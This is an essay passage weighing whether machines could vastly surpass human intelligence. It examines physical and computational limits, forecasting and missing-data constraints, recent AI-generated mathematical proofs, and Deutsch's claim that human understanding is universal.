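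Most of these limits come from the brain's materials. A chip has no membrane channels, does not have to pass through a birth canal and can use far more energy than a body could supply. *Scientific American* itself notes that engineers can start again with new technology, whereas evolution has to work with parts that are half a billion years old. The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* develops this reply at length. It accepts that brains still beat supercomputers at some simple tasks because so many of their parts work at once, but treats this as a reason machines may take longer to catch up, not a reason they never could. The reply is weaker for wiring, since large computers also use time and energy to move information. Other physical limits apply to machines too.

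*Scientific American* gives another reason to think brains may have little room left to improve. Bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have brains that look very different, yet their circuits for vision, smell and navigation have the same basic arrangement. A solution that evolved separately several times is often a mature one. But all these circuits are made of neurons, so their similarity is little evidence about what other materials could do. And if the arrangement is good for thinking in general, engineers can copy it in faster hardware.

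The neuroscientist Erik Hoel claims that the trade-offs lie in thinking itself, so that improving attention, for example, might harm memory. He points to savants who are brilliant at one thing and impaired in others. The *organic lunches* post replies that people's mental abilities are positively correlated, and that some savants function well in general. This shows that the trade-offs are not strict within the human range. A machine might still face trade-offs beyond that range, but it could switch between ways of thinking to suit the task, which people can do only to a limited extent.

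### The range of human ability

Some people are far better thinkers than others, although all human brains are built to nearly the same plan. Yudkowsky infers that a small improvement in design can make a large practical difference. He argues that, on any objective scale, the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. A machine that reached the average human level might therefore pass Einstein soon afterwards.

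Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* contrasts this with the researcher Katja Grace's historical evidence that chess programs took about 50 years to progress from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Grace also doubts that differences between people show how easy intelligence is to improve. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, so people may differ largely in how many faults they carry. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean its designer could easily make it better. Einstein might then have had the ordinary human design with unusually few faults, and exceeding that design could be much harder than approaching it.

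Studies of very able people show no sign that the benefits of greater ability level off. Sotala cites a long-running study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young Americans. Among those in the top 1% of ability, 32% of the highest quarter later earned a doctorate, compared with 20% of the lowest quarter. In the highest quarter, 7.5% earned patents, compared with 3.8% in the lowest and 19% in a group selected for ability at the one-in-10,000 level. However, people partly compete for doctorates and patents, so a slight edge in ability can bring a large reward. The study also can't show what happens beyond the human range.

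The physicist Stephen Hsu has calculated that genetic engineering could in principle produce people 100 standard deviations above average in intelligence. His calculation extends a pattern among existing people to a level where nobody has tested it. An IQ score also measures how someone ranks among other people, so an IQ of 1,000 has no clear meaning.

### What better mental models could do

In the 2017 paper, Sotala looks instead to the psychology of expertise for room to improve. He treats intelligence as the ability to predict, from little data, which actions will best achieve a goal. Human experts do this with mental representations, which they use to recognize what matters in a situation and predict what will happen next. In one case, a firefighter's crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than he expected. This prompted him to order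 everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed moments later. The fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He at first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception.

Experts acquire such representations through practice with good feedback, in fields that are regular enough to learn. Weather forecasters have both. Intelligence analysts often face unique cases and never find out whether they were right, so they improve much less with experience. A machine would face the same problem, since no amount of processing can extract a pattern that isn't in its data. But how predictable a field is also depends on what the predictor knows. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories and learned which signs to look for.

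Sotala suggests that a machine could improve on mental simulation, which experts use when a situation is unfamiliar. People's simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. One professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the move from socialism to a market economy, but he expected the government to close unproductive factories more ruthlessly than it did. A machine could include the government's willingness to close factories and thousands of other causes in an explicit model, compare its predictions with events and correct the parts that failed. It could also investigate many causes at once while another process kept track of the whole question.

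The best evidence that better simulation improves predictions comes from a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The contest scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2, and always answering 50% would score 0.5. After the first year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the rest 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07, although easier questions may explain part of the drop. They were also more accurate about events 300 days ahead than the others were about events 100 days ahead. Since some of them spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, Sotala infers that considering slightly more causes can greatly improve a prediction. But the superforecasters may also have chosen better causes or weighed them better, so a machine that models more causes might not improve as much.

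The other opportunity Sotala identifies is faster learning. Chess players improve by predicting a grandmaster's next move in a published game, checking the answer and working out what they missed. People can keep this up only for short periods, while a machine with enough computing power could do it with everything it observed. Recorded conversations could provide similar feedback about social behaviour. Physics would probably still need new experiments, and the machine would have to wait for their results.

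Sotala concludes that a machine could plausibly outperform people in many fields by adapting to events faster and better, though no machine could make a single plan covering every possibility. It is unclear how much better the machine would be at prediction. Sotala deliberately assumes only that its models would be roughly like human ones, but more numerous and detailed, so the argument supports superiority in degree without settling whether a machine could also be superior in kind.

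## Physical, computational and informational limits

Computers don't have many of the brain's constraints, but some limits apply to anything that thinks. Genewein and colleagues list several and conclude that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". But a limit counts against the possibility of strong superintelligence only if it is close to what people can already do.

### Energy, speed, storage and size

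In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy it takes to erase a bit, which means resetting a memory cell to a known value whatever it held before. The lost information has to leave as heat, and this takes at least

E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a device running on the brain's 20 watts could erase up to 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses passes on one signal a second, each signal uses about 2 × 10^−13 joules, nearly 70 million times the minimum for one bit. A signal may do the work of many erasures, but even at 1,000 erasures per signal the brain would use almost 70,000 times the minimum. A computer that never discarded information could in principle use less energy than Landauer's formula implies,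 because the formula applies only to erasing.

Simulating a brain could take more energy than the brain itself uses. At the top of the range Sotala cites, 10^25 operations a second, a simulation would need at least 30 kilowatts if each operation erased one bit. That is 1,500 times what a brain uses, but only about as much as a few dozen large AI chips use.

Hans Bremermann, a mathematician and biophysicist, proposed a ceiling on computing speed in 1962. A system's energy limits how quickly it can change from one distinguishable state to another, and Bremermann counted all of a computer's mass as energy:

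bits per second = mc²/h

Here m is the mass, c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. The limit is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. No real computer will come close, because it would have to use its entire mass as energy for computation.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein published a limit on stored information in 1981. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

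I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For an object with the brain's mass and a radius of 7.5 centimetres, this comes to about 2.7 × 10^42 bits. The brain would hold about 10^15 bits if each synapse stored ten.

The speed of light limits how wide a machine can be before signals take longer to cross it than to cross a brain. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, less than the usual upper figure of some hundreds. At 120 metres a second, a signal crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 1.25 milliseconds. Light travels 375 kilometres in that time, so a machine could be that wide with the same delay. In glass fibre, where light moves at about two-thirds of its full speed, the limit would be 250 kilometres.

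| Limit | Ceiling for a machine like the brain | Rough figure for the brain | Room above the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (20 watts) | 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second | 10^14 signals a second | 70 million times |
| Speed (1.4 kilograms) | 2 × 10^50 bits a second | 10^14 signals a second | 10^36 times |
| Storage (15 centimetres wide) | 3 × 10^42 bits | 10^15 bits | 10^27 times |
| Signal speed | 300 million metres a second | At most about 120 metres a second | At least 2.5 million times |

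The brain figures could be wrong by a factor of thousands without bringing any of these limits near human level. Signal speed is the tightest limit, and it forces a trade-off between size and speed. A machine that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person can be at most 375 metres wide if its parts are to communicate as quickly, relative to its thinking speed, as the brain's do. At a million times faster, the maximum is less than 40 centimetres. Each part of a larger machine could still think that fast, but the whole would work more like an organisation whose offices exchange letters than like a single mind.

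### Questions that no program can settle

Some limits would remain even for a computer with unlimited energy and time. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. If someone had such a program, called Checker, they could use it to write another program, called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and uses Checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If Checker's answer is yes, Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is no, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what Checker predicts, so Checker is wrong about Contrary.

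This is the halting problem, and it also prevents any computer from running AIXI. But Turing's proof rules out only a method that works for every program. A program that counts down from ten will clearly stop, and much harder cases have answers too. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and stop if it found one. For more than 160 years, nobody knew whether that search would end. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes Anthropic's AI proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, so we now know that the search would never end.

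Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 sets a similar limit on proof. For any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a program could list, some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms. Gödel built a statement that amounts to "these axioms do not prove this statement". If the axioms proved it, they would contradict themselves. Since they are consistent, they don't prove it, so the statement is true. A mathematician or a machine can add it as a new axiom, but the larger set will leave some other statement open.

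Neither theorem sets a level of ability that a machine cannot exceed. A machine could answer a billion times as many mathematical questions as people ever will and still leave infinitely many unanswered.

### Problems that take too long

Many problems have a method that is certain to work but takes far too long. One is 3-SAT, which involves a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to determine whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition is satisfied. Engineers can turn timetabling and circuit verification into problems of this sort. A proposed solution is easy to check, but trying every combination of n variables can mean checking 2^n of them.

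Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. 3-SAT is NP-hard. The P versus NP question is whether 3-SAT has a fast method, and most experts expect that it doesn't.

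Exhaustive search is impractical for a hundred two-valued variables. A computer that tried a billion combinations a second could need 40 trillion years, and one a million times faster could need 40 million years. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes an algorithm from 1985 that takes about 1.618^n steps for n variables instead of 2^n. Leaving aside a smaller factor for the length of the list, the slower computer could then need 25,000 years and the faster one about nine days, so neither the faster computer nor the better algorithm would be enough alone.

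Experts can also be wrong about where such limits lie. From 1999 many of them relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's method grows slightly more slowly than n. The method doesn't improve on existing ones for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It has no practical use for 3-SAT so far either. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's version beats exhaustive search only above 10^10,000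 variables, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

P versus NP itself had no published answer in late November 2026, although *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) describes speculation about unpublished results. After the October proofs, Aaronson lowered his confidence that no fast method exists from 97% to 95%. He raised it to 96% when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic version of the conjecture, which concerns formulas built from addition and multiplication.

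Some limits on computing have been proven. Neural networks spend much of their time multiplying grids of numbers, and many experts expected that multiplying two n-by-n grids could take as few as about n² steps. OpenAI proved that the true figure is about n^2.25 (Aaronson, 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). For grids 10,000 numbers wide, the method taught in schools takes 10^12 multiplications, while n^2.25 is 10^9. Ignoring constant factors, even a perfect algorithm would reduce the work only about a thousandfold.

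NP-hardness describes a problem's worst cases, and the cases people care about are often much easier. The best general guarantee for solving the travelling salesman problem with n cities is roughly 2^n steps, which for 85,900 cities is a number with almost 26,000 digits. Yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. They used the layout of the points to rule out vast numbers of routes at once. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest route, and programs can quickly find one within a few per cent of it. Genewein and colleagues likewise note that approximate solutions often do well with far less computing than the worst case requires. But some problems, including those that encryption depends on, seem to be hard in nearly every case, and we can't identify them from NP-hardness alone.

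### Why better heuristics matter more than speed

Planning runs into the same exponential growth. If a planner has 10 options at each step, looking d steps ahead means examining 10^d sequences. A computer that can examine 10^12 sequences can therefore look 12 steps ahead. With a million times more computing power, it can examine 10^18 sequences and look 18 steps ahead, only six more than before.

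A heuristic is a rule of thumb that picks out the options worth considering. The number of steps a planner can search ahead is log(sequences examined) / log(options per step), so cutting the options per step lets it search much further ahead.

| Options considered at each step | Steps ahead with 10^12 sequences | Steps ahead with 10^18 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | About 25 | About 38 |
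| 2 | About 40 | About 60 |

A planner that considers only the two best options at each step searches further ahead than one that considers all ten with a million times more computing. Giving each planner a million times more computing would add 20 steps to the first one's search and six to the second's. But the heuristic that picks the two options has to be very reliable. If it keeps the right option 95% of the time, the chance that it never discards it in 40 steps is only 13%. At 99.9%, the chance is 96%.

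Genewein and colleagues write that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess. They credit the breakthroughs to better ways of narrowing a search and to programs that estimate how good a position is without playing it out. Computing power can still help indirectly, because developers can use it to train networks with better heuristics. The six-step result therefore limits machines that only get faster. It is not evidence that human heuristics are the best possible.

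Quantum computers would not remove the problem. The best general quantum search needs about the square root of the usual number of steps, which at most doubles how far ahead the planner can search. Quantum computers do much better on some problems with special structure, but Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports an AI proof that rules out one class of very large speed-ups, for yes-or-no questions about huge collections of random bits.

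### Chaos and the limits of forecasting

In a chaotic system, small errors in measurement grow exponentially until they swamp the forecast. If τ is the time an error takes to grow about 2.7-fold, a forecast stays useful for roughly

T = τ × ln(largest acceptable error / initial error)

Measuring 1,000 times more precisely extends a forecast by ln(1,000), or about 7, error-growth times (τ). If τ is two days, a thousandfold improvement in every instrument adds about two weeks, and another thousandfold improvement adds only two more.

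How much this matters depends on the system. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, but τ is around five million years, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Weather is harder to predict than the formula suggests, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones. Meteorologists commonly put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks, and today's forecasts are useful for perhaps ten days, so a superintelligence could extend them by days but not by months. It could still predict averages, such as how wet a typical winter will be. It could also avoid the need for some long forecasts by acting, checking the result and adjusting.

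Politics and economics have no agreed value of τ. Most participants in Tetlock's contest were clearly not at the limit, since the superforecasters did much better than they did. No one knows how far the superforecasters were from the limit.

If a machine can't simulate a system accurately enough, it has to experiment on the real one and wait for the results. Genewein and colleagues give living organisms, economies and societies as examples. A trial that asks whether a drug improves survival after five years takes five years, however fast its designer thinks. A machine might find an early sign in the blood that predicts survival, but someone would first have to follow patients long enough to show that the sign is reliable.

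### Missing data

Reasoning also cannot replace facts that nobody has observed. The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski develop this point in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, using surveys that some people do not answer. The average for the whole population is

(average among those who answer × share who answer) + (average among the rest × share who do not)

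The survey provides everything needed to calculate the overall average except the average among people who did not respond. If the quantity lies between 0 and 1, that missing average could be anything from 0 to 1, so the range of possible overall averages is as wide as the share of people who did not respond.

Election polls in the United States now commonly have response rates below 2%. Suppose that 2% of people respond and 52% of those respondents support one candidate. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't respond, her overall support could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. Polling a hundred times as many people would not narrow this range if only 2% of them responded. Pollsters get an exact figure by assuming that people who don't respond have the same views as similar people who do. A more cautious assumption, that support in the two groups differs by at most five percentage points,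 gives a range from 47% to 57%, which leaves the winner uncertain. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off that Dominitz and Manski call the law of decreasing credibility.

The problem is deeper in medicine, because nobody can observe how a patient who took drug A would have fared on drug B. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable on average, but in real trials some patients drop out or don't take the drug they were given. Filling the gaps with artificial data does not help, because whoever generates the data has to assume what the missing values look like.

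Dominitz and Manski see intelligence largely as the ability to judge which possibilities are realistic, without ruling out too many or too few. They find no sign that current machine learning systems will do this better than people when data are missing. Their equation does not show that machines can't do better, because it limits everyone equally and does not determine who would choose better assumptions. A machine could compare thousands of past polls with the election results and learn how non-respondents tended to vote. It could also find a different kind of data, such as tax records for people who won't state their income, which the two economists agree can solve the problem. Where no such records exist, a more intelligent reasoner should give a wide range rather than a better guess.

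### Whether intelligence is the bottleneck

Some sceptics accept that machines could think far better than people but doubt that this would achieve much, because a lack of good thinking is seldom what limits progress. A physicist with a good idea may have to wait for a rare metal, time on a particle accelerator or next year's budget. Far more scientists work today than in 1950, yet progress in fundamental physics has not sped up proportionately. Even OpenAI, which sells AI to scientists, grants that it can take years to turn the right idea into a product or treatment.

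The comparison with 1950 is weak evidence about what a much better mind could do, though. Hiring more scientists adds minds of about the same ability, and their predecessors had already solved many of the easier problems. A thousand chimpanzees with a particle accelerator would discover nothing, even with a bigger budget.

Much of the work that slows research is also thinking. OpenAI (2026) lists reading huge literatures, turning ideas into code, checking calculations and deciding which experiments are most promising. Those decisions affect how long researchers wait for results. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium and each test takes a week. Testing them one after another could take 19 years. A biologist who tests a mixture of 500, then 250 from whichever half contains the active compound, and so on, will find it in ten weeks, which cuts the delay by up to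 99%. Information sets a limit on further improvement, because nine yes-or-no tests have only 512 possible patterns of results, so no intelligence could guarantee to find the compound with fewer than ten.

In mathematics, progress was clearly limited by thinking. For decades computer scientists looked for a non-random method of finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, in time proportional to the network's size. One of them, Aaronson's wife, spent about two years on the problem. In November 2026 three researchers published a solution and credited its main ideas entirely to an AI model. The sceptics' argument is stronger in fields such as drug testing or the study of ageing, where some waiting is unavoidable and only experiments can provide the missing facts. Their argument there is about how soon a superintelligence could produce results,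 and a machine could be far more intelligent than people even if its results arrived slowly.

### Which limits lie near human ability

Omniscience is impossible for several reasons. No procedure can settle every mathematical question, no instrument can measure a chaotic system precisely enough to forecast it indefinitely, and some facts leave no record. Knowledge of the present is also incomplete, since a signal from Mars takes at least three minutes to reach Earth.

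People already perform as well as possible on some tasks. Two careful players always draw at tic-tac-toe, and a superintelligence could do no better against either. Two-week weather forecasts are close to the limit, although people needed satellites and supercomputers to get there. A poll with a 2% response rate may leave an expert and a superintelligence equally unsure who will win. The DeepMind bar requires a machine to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks, but no machine can outperform experts who are already doing as well as anyone could. If most tasks were like this, strong superintelligence would be impossible.

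Most tasks do not seem to be like this. Even within meteorology, a machine could design better instruments or plan better flood defences without forecasting any further ahead. On these estimates, the physical ceilings are at least tens of thousands of times above the brain, and the AI proofs of 2026 settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. So no known limit puts a general ceiling near human ability. But as Genewein and colleagues point out, we also cannot tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could perform a particular feat, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain.

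## The argument that human understanding is already universal

No known limit puts a ceiling near human ability, but the room above people might only allow greater speed, memory and accuracy. Several writers think so, because they believe that people can already understand anything that any mind could understand. The main argument for this has five steps:

1. A person can follow any explicit procedure, one step at a time.
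2. Notes and computers can extend a person's memory and speed without any fixed limit.
3. If something is understandable at all, some explicit procedure leads to understanding it.
4. Therefore a person with enough time and equipment could understand anything understandable.
5. Therefore no mind can be superior to people in kind.

### Universal explainers and universal learners

David Deutsch calls people universal explainers, meaning they can explain anything that has an explanation. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he divides his case into hardware and software. On hardware, he says the brain is Turing-complete, so it could run any program given enough time and memory. The hardware of different minds then differs only in speed and memory, and people can add both by using whatever technology the faster mind uses. Deutsch says in Naval's *The Deutsch Files II* (2024) that aliens could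 have faster computers with more memory, but not computers that calculate things ours never could, unless current physics is wrong.

On software, Deutsch responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch's reply, reproduced in the post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, is that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If no equipment could help, then Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch compares to believing in the Greek goddess Persephone. If other minds had special hardware for certain concepts, people could have it too, because an artificial device could send the same signals to the rest of a human brain.

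Deutsch also thinks that explanation can lead to ideas that evolution can't produce. Evolution moves in small steps, each of which has to result in a living organism. It will never produce a defence against asteroids, because large ones hit the Earth too rarely for natural selection to favour one. An engineer can propose a completely new aircraft tail in one sentence and then look for faults in it. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), Deutsch says that being universal means "We can get to any idea".

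DragonGod, who prefers the term "universal learner", draws an analogy with computer science. A finite-state machine is a computer with a fixed amount of memory. It can't check whether every opening bracket in a text has a closing one if the brackets can nest to any depth, because it eventually runs out of memory for counting them. A Turing machine can do this because it can always use more memory. Nobody knows how to build a machine that computes anything a Turing machine cannot. DragonGod thinks brains made a similar jump somewhere between honeybees and people, and that there is no higher level. An ant's brain might also be a universal computer in principle, but nobody can teach an ant to use it as one.

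Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes a similar view. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* quotes him as calling brains and AI approximate Turing machines, which could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He was replying to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who denies that human intelligence is general. According to Webull, LeCun granted the theoretical point but answered that the brain can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions.

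LeCun is right that a brain can compute only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. A table that gives an arbitrary yes-or-no answer for every combination of n yes-or-no facts takes 2^n bits, so a brain that stored 10^15 bits could hold such a table for at most 49 facts. But a machine with a billion times more storage could manage only 79, and most of these tables contain no pattern to understand. The limit applies to every mind, so it doesn't show that a machine could be superior in kind.

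### An evolutionary ceiling and a list of eight modes

In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, an essay in *Philosophy Now*, Miles argues that evolution limits how intelligent a species can become. Cleverer apes are better at cheating one another, so their groups have to stay small. Chimpanzees rarely live in groups of more than a hundred, and he thinks this kept intelligence low until language appeared. Language and culture then allowed people to cooperate in enormous groups, but Miles thinks natural selection stopped favouring greater intelligence at that point. He concludes that no species anywhere will evolve to be cleverer than us, although another species might have far more advanced technology.

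Culture doesn't always stop natural selection. For example, genes that let adults digest milk spread after people began keeping dairy animals. And even if Miles is right about intelligence, his ceiling applies only to minds that evolved naturally. Engineers can build a cleverer machine whether or not natural selection would have favoured it.

The eight-mode argument starts from a definition of intelligence as the capacity to resolve incoherence under constraint, such as making sense of conflicting reports in too little time. The constraint can be on resources, information or structure, and a mind can respond by reallocating, reinterpreting, restructuring or reorganising. These constraints and responses supposedly produce exactly eight modes of thinking. More speed or memory would make the modes work better but could not add a ninth, so on this view a superintelligence would differ from an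 ordinary intelligence only in how well it used the same modes.

The conclusion depends on how one counts modes. Four responses to three sorts of constraint make twelve combinations, so someone has to decide which to merge or leave out. One also can't infer much about what a system can do from a short list of its modes. Engineers can build any digital circuit from a single component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. A pocket calculator and a supercomputer would therefore each count as having one mode, though they differ greatly in what they can do.

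Chimpanzees are a further problem for the list. If they already have all eight modes, then people differ from them only in equipment, and there could be an equally large gap above people. If chimpanzees lack a mode, then minds can gain modes, and we need a better reason to think the gains stop at eight than that nobody can imagine a ninth. Defenders of the list also suggest that a result nobody could ever explain to people would be noise and not intelligence. But few people would call a machine's drug noise if it cured every patient who took it, even if nobody could explain how it worked.

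### Following a procedure without understanding it

Being able to carry out a procedure doesn't guarantee understanding. John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing a word of the language. A commenter on *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* makes a similar point with the Ackermann function, a short rule whose results grow so fast that the one for inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. Someone with endless time and paper could work out the result for 5 and 5 but would gain no real sense of what it meant. People can also understand things about the function without calculating it, such as why it always gives an answer.

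Deutsch doesn't equate computing with understanding, since he considers separately whether people might have a failing that automation could not fix. He therefore needs more than the brain's ability to run any program to show that people can explain everything. His reply to Rees, that inexplicable things would be supernatural, doesn't address Rees's suggestion that some things have explanations *people* could not grasp. Something can be beyond a species' understanding without being supernatural, as eclipses are for dogs.

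Deutsch answers that dogs don't explain anything, whereas people acquired the whole ability to explain in one jump. He calls this a guess and compares it to the invention of better number systems. Ten digits and a rule about their positions are enough to write any whole number. But writing one half requires a new symbol, and no finite string of digits gives the square root of 2 exactly. A system can be universal for one purpose and incomplete for another, so one jump to universality doesn't rule out further jumps.

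Running a program is also much easier than finding the right one. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch himself says that a universal machine has almost no built-in knowledge, and that the main problem is creating the knowledge to program it. Trying every possible 100-bit program would take trillions of years, even at a billion programs a second. Unlimited time would solve this, but it would help other creatures as much as humans. A chimpanzee that hit keys at random forever would almost certainly type every proof there is, but it would not recognize any of them, because recognizing a correct proof requires understanding.

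No learner is universal in the strictest sense. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains a proof that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The proof applies to any program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for each possible next digit. We can build a sequence by running the program at every step and choosing a digit to which it gives a probability of no more than 50%. If it gives 1 a probability of 80%, the next digit is 0. A second program can produce the whole sequence by running the first one and applying this rule, so the sequence has a pattern, but the first program will never learn it, however many digits it reads.

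If a program could copy how people predict things, there is some computable sequence of digits that people would never learn to predict just by watching. Another machine could learn that sequence as well as everything people can learn, by predicting the sequence until a digit failed to match and using the human method from then on. So nobody can learn every computable pattern just by watching, and every learner has a possible superior. But this isn't superiority in kind, because a person could easily understand the pattern once someone explained the rule.

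### Ideas too large to hold in mind

DragonGod accepts that some concepts are too large for anyone's working memory, but thinks that paper and computers solve the problem. They can store all the parts of an idea, but the idea may make sense only to a mind that considers those parts together. If an idea has 50 parts and each one affects all the others, there are 1,225 pairs to consider. A person could check every pair from notes and still not see why the idea works as a whole.

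People usually deal with an idea that has many parts by grouping several parts into one. A student who has mastered fractions no longer thinks about cutting up cakes, and can use a fraction as a single part of a larger idea. This works when a short summary captures everything that matters about the parts. Nobody has shown that every understandable idea can be summarised in stages like this.

Chess shows why failures of understanding are hard to interpret. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves. Grandmasters can follow each move but see no plan behind many of them. There may be no plan, and the moves may be right only because every alternative turns out worse. In that case, a far better mind would find nothing more to understand.

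Deutsch would go beyond notes and add hardware to the brain itself. Another commenter on *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* agrees that someone whose brain gradually merged with a machine might understand anything, but doubts that they could explain it to their earlier self. It is unclear whether this would still be human understanding. Deutsch also told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a human intellect. If changes that drastic count as equipment, apes aren't inferior to people in kind either, and the distinction is no longer useful. If they don't count, people have only their notes, their computers and their existing ways of thinking, and Deutsch would have to show that these are enough to understand anything.

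### Where the threshold would fall

If minds become universal at some threshold, some people might be below it. Patel raised this with Deutsch, citing a survey that put 21–24% of Americans at the lowest level of literacy, where people can't, for example, total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that too many people are affected for faulty hardware to be the cause, so it must be software, by which he means their knowledge, interests and habits of thought. To illustrate the role of interest, he described a colleague who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, and relatives of his own who learned new languages quickly when they had to emigrate. He accepts that hardware does limit some people, such as those with brain damage.

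Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unidentified trait might lead both families to treat the twins alike. That is possible, but genes that affect the brain are a simpler explanation. Even so, the twin studies can't settle whether human understanding is universal, because they measure differences between people after ordinary lives and schooling, not what any of those people could learn in a thousand years.

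The argument faces difficulties wherever the threshold for universal understanding lies. If only the greatest mathematicians reach it, most people's understanding isn't universal. If almost everyone reaches it, people who study hard and never grasp algebra must lack time, good teaching or interest. If there is no sharp threshold and people understand more as their ability rises, a mind above the human range might understand more still.

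A commenter who agrees with DragonGod thinks that nearly everyone in their discussion could learn any concept that the mathematician Terence Tao understands. The commenter asks readers to imagine devoting their lives to one of Tao's theorems, with experts always available to answer questions. Many people probably would understand it eventually. But a human has already had the ideas in Tao's theorems, so the thought experiment suggests only that people can understand any idea another person has had, not that humans can have every idea.

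### Ideas that no human could have

Nobody can name an idea that is beyond all human beings, but we would expect that whether or not such ideas exist. LeCun makes this point in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), saying that people are general "in all of the problems that we can imagine" but that there are many they can't imagine. DragonGod distrusts this reasoning because human language seems able to describe any problem. That may be so, but a problem that is easy to describe, such as how to predict a particular signal, can have a solution that we could never grasp.

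Indirect evidence could still show that we were missing something. Suppose several machines could predict a signal that looked random to us, and could teach the method to other machines, but no person had learned it after centuries of lessons. That would be good evidence that the machines were superior in kind, though not proof, because people might still learn it.

Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could prove his theory wrong, because it is philosophical. He defends it by arguing that anyone who claims human understanding has a limit must explain why that limit exists, as mathematicians did when they proved that some questions are undecidable. This is a reasonable demand, but it applies equally to the claim that human understanding has no limit. Neither side can meet it until somebody explains how people come up with explanations.

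### Chimpanzees and people

The difference between chimpanzees and people is the best reason to take superiority in kind seriously. Chimpanzees can't learn quantum theory, and they don't seem to know that they are missing it. It would be a coincidence if no mind could surpass ours in the same way.

But *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that people might be only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates, and that the rest of their advantage comes from language, which lets each generation build on the last. Chimpanzees even do better than people on some tests of short-term memory. If language was a single step that a species either takes or doesn't, machines can't gain the same advantage by taking it again, so they might become geniuses that people can still understand.

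It would help to know how intelligent people are without language, but the evidence is poor. Genie, an American girl, spent her first 13 years in isolation and never fully learned to speak. At 14 she had a mental age between five and eight. Her family had also abused her severely, so nobody can tell how much of the harm came from the lack of language.

Commenters on *How Smart Are Humans?* reply that human language is a crude way to pass on knowledge, and that machines could do much better by copying or merging minds. They add that language is part of thinking, since people reason in words and write notes to themselves. A monkey that could communicate perfectly but was otherwise unchanged might still be unable to learn calculus. These are good reasons to expect machines to have a large advantage, but copying and merging would mostly let them learn faster and more broadly, which is superiority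 in degree.

The comparison shows that evolution has produced one very large gap between minds, but we can't infer from a single case whether another is possible. DragonGod's view that nothing lies above the human level would follow if people were already universal learners, but that is the claim in dispute.

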